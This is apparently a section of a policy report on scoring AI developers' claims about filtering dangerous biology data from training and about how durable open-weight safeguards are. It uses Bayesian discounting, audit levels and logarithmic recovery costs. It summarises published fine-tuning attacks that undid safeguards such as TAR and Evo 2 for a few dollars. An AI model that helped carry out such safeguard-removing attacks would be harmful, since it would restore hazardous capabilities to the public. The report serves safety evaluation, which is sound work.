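points = value of the claim if true × probability that the claim is true

If data filtering is worth five points and the rater thinks a claim is 56 per cent likely to be true, the developer gets 2.8. That is too much for some developers and too little for others, but if the probabilities are about right, the errors roughly cancel out over many claims.

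The rater should first decide how much a claimed practice would be worth if the claim were true, because a developer can truthfully report a practice that has no value. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false information, then mixed them into the last phase of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests. A developer who truthfully reported this practice would deserve no points for it.

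### From a bare statement to an independent attack

Developers can support a filtering claim in several ways, which form a rough ladder:

- In a bare statement, the developer names a dangerous subject and writes that it filtered it out.
- With specifics, the developer adds details such as the training stage, the type of filter, the share of data removed and the measured misses.
- With released code or data, outsiders can run the filter or search the corpus themselves.
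- With auditor access, an outsider inspects a corpus and training records that stay private.
- In an independent attack, outsiders try to restore the missing knowledge in the released model.

An attack provides evidence about durability, whereas everything below it on the ladder concerns the practice.

Commercial claims sit near the bottom, because developers publish so little about their filters.

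### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. The table lists what matters for a filtering claim. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Evidence about training | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
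| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's own attestations | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Subsets of the training data and samples of the logs | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data, with cryptographic records of the run | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion |
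| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

A developer could truthfully advertise an AAL-1 audit even if the auditor had only the company's word that it filtered the data. For this purpose, such an audit belongs no higher than specifics. An AAL-2 audit is better, but the auditor sees only a sample of the data, and a filter's misses are so rare and scattered that the sample can easily contain none of them. The auditor sees the whole corpus only at AAL-3 and above. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, so raters will seldom see such evidence for now.

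The levels suit open-weight models imperfectly. Brundage and colleagues designed them for companies whose systems keep changing, and they warn that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. The weights of a released model don't change, so a finding about the data behind them remains valid. Outsiders can also compare files to confirm that the auditor examined the right model, while auditors of a closed model need statistical tests. But the developer must have kept the corpus and logs for the audit.

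A company's internal reviewers don't count as auditors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's attack on its own model and agreed that the model stayed below the "High" risk threshold. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance by themselves.

### GRADE in medicine

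Medical guideline panels face a similar problem when they combine studies of different quality. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. It can raise the rating for reasons such as a very large effect or one that grows with the dose.

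Most of these reasons carry over to tampering tests. A developer's test of its own model has a risk of bias. A test on an earlier checkpoint, or on a subject other than the filtered one, is indirect. A single attack run is imprecise, as the repeated attacks on TAR showed. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, wider filters generally did more damage to the models' grasp of viral proteins. This resembles a dose effect and makes it more likely that the filters caused the damage.

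The assurance levels mainly describe an auditor's access, and GRADE describes a whole body of evidence. Neither assigns probabilities to its categories, so a rater who wants to multiply points by a probability has to choose the probabilities. The most useful practice to copy from GRADE is recording a reason for every adjustment. A rater could place a claim on the ladder, then lower its probability for each recorded defect in the evidence.

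### Calculating the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer filtered its data, given that it claims to have done so:

*P*(filtered | claim) = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the prior probability, before the rater sees any claim, that a developer filtered its data. The share of filtering developers who make the claim is *t*, and the share of other developers who make it is *f*.

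Suppose that 30 of 100 developers filtered their data. If 90 per cent of those 30 say they did, 27 claims are true. If 30 per cent of the other 70 also claim to have filtered, 21 claims are false. The probability that a given claim is true is therefore 27 out of 48, or 0.56.

Now suppose developers learn that the claim earns points, and 90 per cent of those who did not filter start making it. There are now 63 false claims alongside the 27 true ones, so the probability that a developer making the claim did filter falls to 0.3. That was the rater's estimate before seeing any claim, so the claim no longer provides any evidence of filtering.

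False claims here include honest mistakes and wording that overstates what the developer did, so a high *f* need not mean that most developers lie.

### How many points silence earns

The same inputs give the probability that a developer who makes no claim has filtered its data. In the first example, 52 developers make no claim and 3 of them filtered, so the probability is 6 per cent. If filtering is worth five points, each of these developers gets 0.3 points. The table shows what happens as more developers make false claims.

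| Share of non-filtering developers who claim to filter | Points for a claim | Points for silence | Gain from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Once both groups make the claim equally often, a developer gains nothing by making it, so the discount would remove the reward for empty claims if the rater kept *f* up to date. But the rater can't observe *f*. A rater who still assumed 30 per cent after *f* had reached 90 per cent would give 2.8 points for claims worth 1.5.

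A silent developer also scores higher if careful developers often fail to mention their work. If only half of those who filter say so, the probability that a silent developer filtered rises from 6 to 23 per cent, which is worth 1.2 points. This is plausible, since OpenAI left its reduced use of biology datasets out of the gpt-oss model card's paragraph on pretraining data.

A rater can learn more by asking developers directly whether they filtered their data. Suppose that 98 per cent of those who did would confirm it, while 30 per cent of those who didn't would still claim it. A developer who declined to confirm it would then have about a 1 per cent chance of having filtered. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. They also recommend a fair process for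 settling disputes. Most raters don't have one, so they should at least publish the company's reason for refusing.

If readers object to giving 0.3 points for a filter that nobody claims exists, the rater can subtract the score for silence from every developer's filtering score without changing the differences between developers.

### Putting numbers on the ladder

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

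odds after the evidence = odds before × (*t* / *f*)

The likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, compares how often filtering developers and other developers produce the same evidence. A bare statement has a ratio of 90/30, or 3. If 40 per cent of filtering developers published their code and data in usable form, and 2 per cent of the others published something equally convincing, the ratio would be 20.

The ratios below are judgements, since nobody has measured them. Each covers all the evidence up to its step on the ladder, so the rater uses one ratio per claim and does not multiply several together. The prior is 0.3 throughout.

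| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 1/7 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Bare statement | 3 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Specifics | 5 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Released code or data | 20 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Auditor with access to the whole corpus | 50 | 0.96 | 4.8 |

An independent attack has no ratio here because it gives a measured recovery cost, which the rater scores separately.

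Under the table's scoring, developers gain the most points from the easiest step. Writing one sentence earns 2.5 points, adding specifics earns a further 0.6, and releasing code or data earns a further 1.1. A rater can correct this by assuming from the start that developers will respond to the points, and setting the ratio for a bare statement at 1. A bare statement then earns the same 1.5 points as silence, and adding specifics earns another 1.9.

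A company that has given specifics but doesn't want to publish its data would gain only 1.4 points from an audit of the whole corpus. Few companies would pay several million dollars for that, so the pressure to accept audits will have to come mostly from regulators, insurers or large customers.

### Scoring durability by recovery cost

A safeguard that costs $10 to undo and one that costs $100,000 to undo both fail eventually, so a yes-or-no score for durability would hide a large difference. The rater can instead score the recovery cost, *C*, in dollars. If $10 earns nothing and $1 million earns full marks, the score on a logarithmic scale is

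durability score = (log₁₀ *C* − 1) / 5

with anything below $10 counted as 0 and anything above $1 million as 1. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 0.2. A recovery cost of $80 therefore scores 0.18, $1,000 scores 0.4 and $100,000 scores 0.8.

Both ends of the scale are judgements. The bottom, ten dollars, is an amount almost anyone could spend on an attack. The top corresponds to the seven-figure computing budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for a skilled attacker in their study of gpt-oss.

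A logarithmic scale suits rough cost estimates. Computing prices vary and researchers disagree about how efficiently attackers use computing, so an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale from $10 to $1 million, that error changes the score by 0.06 anywhere between the two ends. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that recovery cost between $47 and $79 for their largest protein model, which gives a score between 0.13 and 0.18. On a linear scale with the same range, even a safeguard that cost $10,000 to defeat would score only 0.01.

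The rater must also define recovery in advance. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, average performance recovered, but performance on some individual mutation tests still lagged at the end of fine-tuning, the worst by 0.136 in correlation. A developer who demanded recovery on every test could report that the same safeguard takes more fine-tuning to undo. The average is safer for comparing developers because a single test without recovery can't decide the result.

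These costs leave out data and skill. Including O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of tens of thousands of dollars for data would change the score substantially, so a rater could publish one score for computing alone and another that includes data.

### Why a measured failure replaces the discount

Until someone tests a durability claim, the rater multiplies the score for the claimed cost of undoing the safeguard by the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a developer claims that undoing its safeguard would cost $10,000, which earns a score of 0.6, and the rater gives this claim a 40 per cent chance of being true. The safeguard then scores 0.24, or 1.2 points out of five.

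Outsiders then undo the safeguard for $50. This shows that recovery costs at most that much, so the safeguard can score no more than 0.14, or 0.7 points. The rater should not also multiply this by 40 per cent, because that figure reflected doubt about whether the safeguard would last, and the attack has resolved that doubt. Averaging 0.14 with the old 0.24 would also be wrong, because it would still give credit for a claim that the attack disproved.

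Even when a defence succeeds in testing, the rater still needs to discount its score for attacks that nobody tried. Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning all the weights, and they say that cheaper attacks may exist, such as editing the weights directly. Their recovery costs are therefore upper limits, and a later attack could lower the scores further.

A failed durability test leaves the filtering score alone unless it also provides evidence about the training data.

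### Five cases under all three rules

The table compares five cases on a ten-point scale, with five points for filtering and five for durability. Under the stated-practice rule, a public claim about either one earns its five points, though a filtering claim must name the subject. Under the second rule, all ten points depend on the model withstanding an independent attack. The last column gives the filtering score, then the durability score.

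| Case | Evidence of filtering | Recovery cost | Stated practice | Independent attack | Discount by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no claim | None | None | 0 | 0 (not tested) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Specifics | Unknown | 5 | 0 (not tested) | 3.4 + 0 = 3.4 |
| Evo 2 | Specifics | Under $4 | 5 | 0 (failed) | 3.4 + 0 = 3.4 |
| Filtered Deep Ignorance model | Released code and data | $42 | 10 | 0 (not tested) | 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 |
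| Llama-3-8B with TAR | None | About $5 | 5 | 0 (failed) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |

Every entry in the second and third columns is a judgement:

- For gpt-oss, OpenAI names the subject, the stage and the source of its filters, but gives neither the share removed nor the misses. A stricter rater would place the claim closer to a bare statement. It gets no durability points because OpenAI makes no claim about how long the filter's effect lasts and nobody has measured it.
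- For Evo 2, the record of filtering comes from Maiwald and colleagues' summary. If the developers' own documents show that outsiders can inspect the training data, the model moves up the ladder and gains 1.1 points. The $4 is the price of Scale AI's successful attack, which did not establish full recovery. If full recovery turned out to cost $80, Evo 2 would gain 0.9 points.
- O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, known as Deep Ignorance after the paper, withstood $42 of fine-tuning. But when the researchers also put the relevant text in the prompt, none of the models held out. The $42 is therefore a minimum for an attacker who only fine-tunes the model and roughly a maximum for one who can also look things up.
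- TAR says nothing about what Meta removed from Llama 3's training data, and the record contains no filtering claim that names a dangerous subject. The papers that broke TAR give no dollar cost. The $5 assumes 1,000 steps with 64 texts of 512 tokens each, at the earlier price for an H100. With texts four times as long, the attack would cost about $21 and TAR would earn 0.3 points for durability.

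The stated-practice rule gives Llama-3-8B with TAR the same score as gpt-oss and Evo 2, although outsiders have broken the only safeguard its developers claimed. The second rule can't rank the five models. Discounting gives most of them different scores, but gpt-oss and Evo 2 tie for different reasons. Nobody has tested the durability of gpt-oss's filter, whereas Evo 2 has failed a test. The "not tested" and "failed" marks should therefore appear beside the discounted scores as well.

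### Changing the prior and the cost scale

The next table shows the discounted totals under a more sceptical prior, a more trusting prior, and two other starting points for the cost scale. The other inputs stay the same.

| Case | Original inputs | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.6 | Scale starts at $1 | Scale starts at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no claim | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
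| Evo 2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Filtered Deep Ignorance model | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B with TAR | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Changing the prior moves gpt-oss's score by 2.6 points but doesn't change the ranking, because a shared prior raises or lowers all the filtering scores together and doesn't affect the durability scores.

The ranks depend on where the cost scale starts. If it starts at $1, Evo 2 moves ahead of gpt-oss, and TAR moves ahead of the release with no claim. Evo 2's advantage is perverse, because Scale AI's successful $4 attack earns it half a point, while gpt-oss gets nothing because nobody has measured its recovery cost. Starting the scale at $10 or $100 avoids this. If it started at $1,000, no safeguard with a measured recovery cost would earn durability points for computing alone.

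A single new test could move the scores more than any of these changes. If outsiders found that undoing gpt-oss's filter cost $2,000, gpt-oss's score would rise by 2.3 points to 5.7, above the Deep Ignorance model's 5.1. If the rater added $20,000 for data to the cost of attacking the Deep Ignorance model, that model's score would rise to 7.8. Raters would do better to gather either figure than to debate whether the prior should be 0.3 or 0.4.

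### False precision

A score of 3.4 under this rule looks like a measurement, but it comes from guesses. A rater can address this by rounding scores to the nearest half point and reporting a range. With priors from 0.1 to 0.6, gpt-oss would score between 1.8 and 4.4 before rounding.

Ranges can also mislead readers. The Deep Ignorance model scores higher than the other model under every shared prior, but its scores across those priors run from 4.1 to 5.5 and overlap the other model's range, so readers might conclude that the order is uncertain. The rater should therefore report whether the order changes as well as how far each score moves. Even then, a newspaper league table will probably include only the middle figure.

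### Raters with different priors

Two careful raters with different priors can score the same sentence differently, and public evidence only partly settles who is right. Under the illustrative inputs, 48 per cent of developers would claim to filter. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten technical reports and found that six, or 60 per cent, mentioned curating data for safety. A rater could match that figure by raising the prior to 0.5, which makes a claim 75 per cent likely to be true. Another could keep the prior at 0.3 and assume that 47 per cent of non-filtering developers make the claim, which lowers the probability to 45 per cent. Both fit the count equally well, and ten reports are a small sample.

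Publishing the inputs lets readers substitute their own. A panel could publish each member's prior anonymously, so readers could see how much the members disagree. This would reveal more than the Future of Life Institute's averaged grades do.

The rater should also use the same prior for every developer. A prior that favored companies with good safety records would put new developers behind for reasons unrelated to their models, and the index presumably scores those records elsewhere. The prior should stay fixed from one edition to the next. The Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition so that readers could follow companies over time, and changing the prior would move every score even if no developer had done anything. When the evidence justifies a change, the rater can recalculate the earlier scores.

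Raters won't agree just because they publish their inputs. Over time, audits could show how often filtering claims are true, and raters could use that rate in place of some of their own judgement. But the companies that volunteer for audits probably have the least to hide, so the rate would make other companies' claims look more reliable than they are.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A rater can multiply likelihood ratios only when each piece of evidence adds independent information. Suppose a developer repeats one sentence about filtering in a model card, a launch post and a technical report. A rater who gave each copy a ratio of 3 and multiplied them would get 27 instead of 3, which would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.92 even though the repeats add no new evidence.

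Test results can overlap too. Hossain and colleagues found that, after tampering, increases in their main measure of harmful answers correlated with increases in three other safety benchmarks at between 0.54 and 0.71. Passing all four would therefore provide less evidence than passing four unrelated tests.

Using a single ratio for the strongest evidence avoids the worst of this double counting, but it can discard useful information. A model might have both a published filter and a clean sample from an AAL-2 audit, which together are better evidence than either alone. How much better depends on whether the auditor found anything that outsiders could not have found in the published filter. The rater has to estimate this and should write down why they chose that estimate.

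### Partial credit for empty claims

Some critics will say that a claim without evidence deserves no points, however likely it is to be true. In the first example, 21 developers who filtered nothing receive 2.8 points each, and the rater can't tell which ones they are. The 27 honest developers lose 2.2 points each, even though the average score is right.

The discount also reflects only whether the developer filtered, so a filter that achieved little can still score well. OpenAI's gpt-oss gets 3.4 points for filtering, although nobody has published a comparison that isolates the filter's effect on the model's biological knowledge. A rater could withhold some points until someone shows that the filter had an effect, for example by giving three of the five points for filtering and two for evidence that it worked.

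A rater could also give no credit for claims without specifics, as the stricter versions of the stated-practice rule do. Scores would become less accurate on average, because some developers who wrote only a bare statement did filter their data, but developers could no longer earn credit with an empty statement. This is probably worthwhile for a public index in which companies try to raise their rank, although developers who invent specifics would still get credit.
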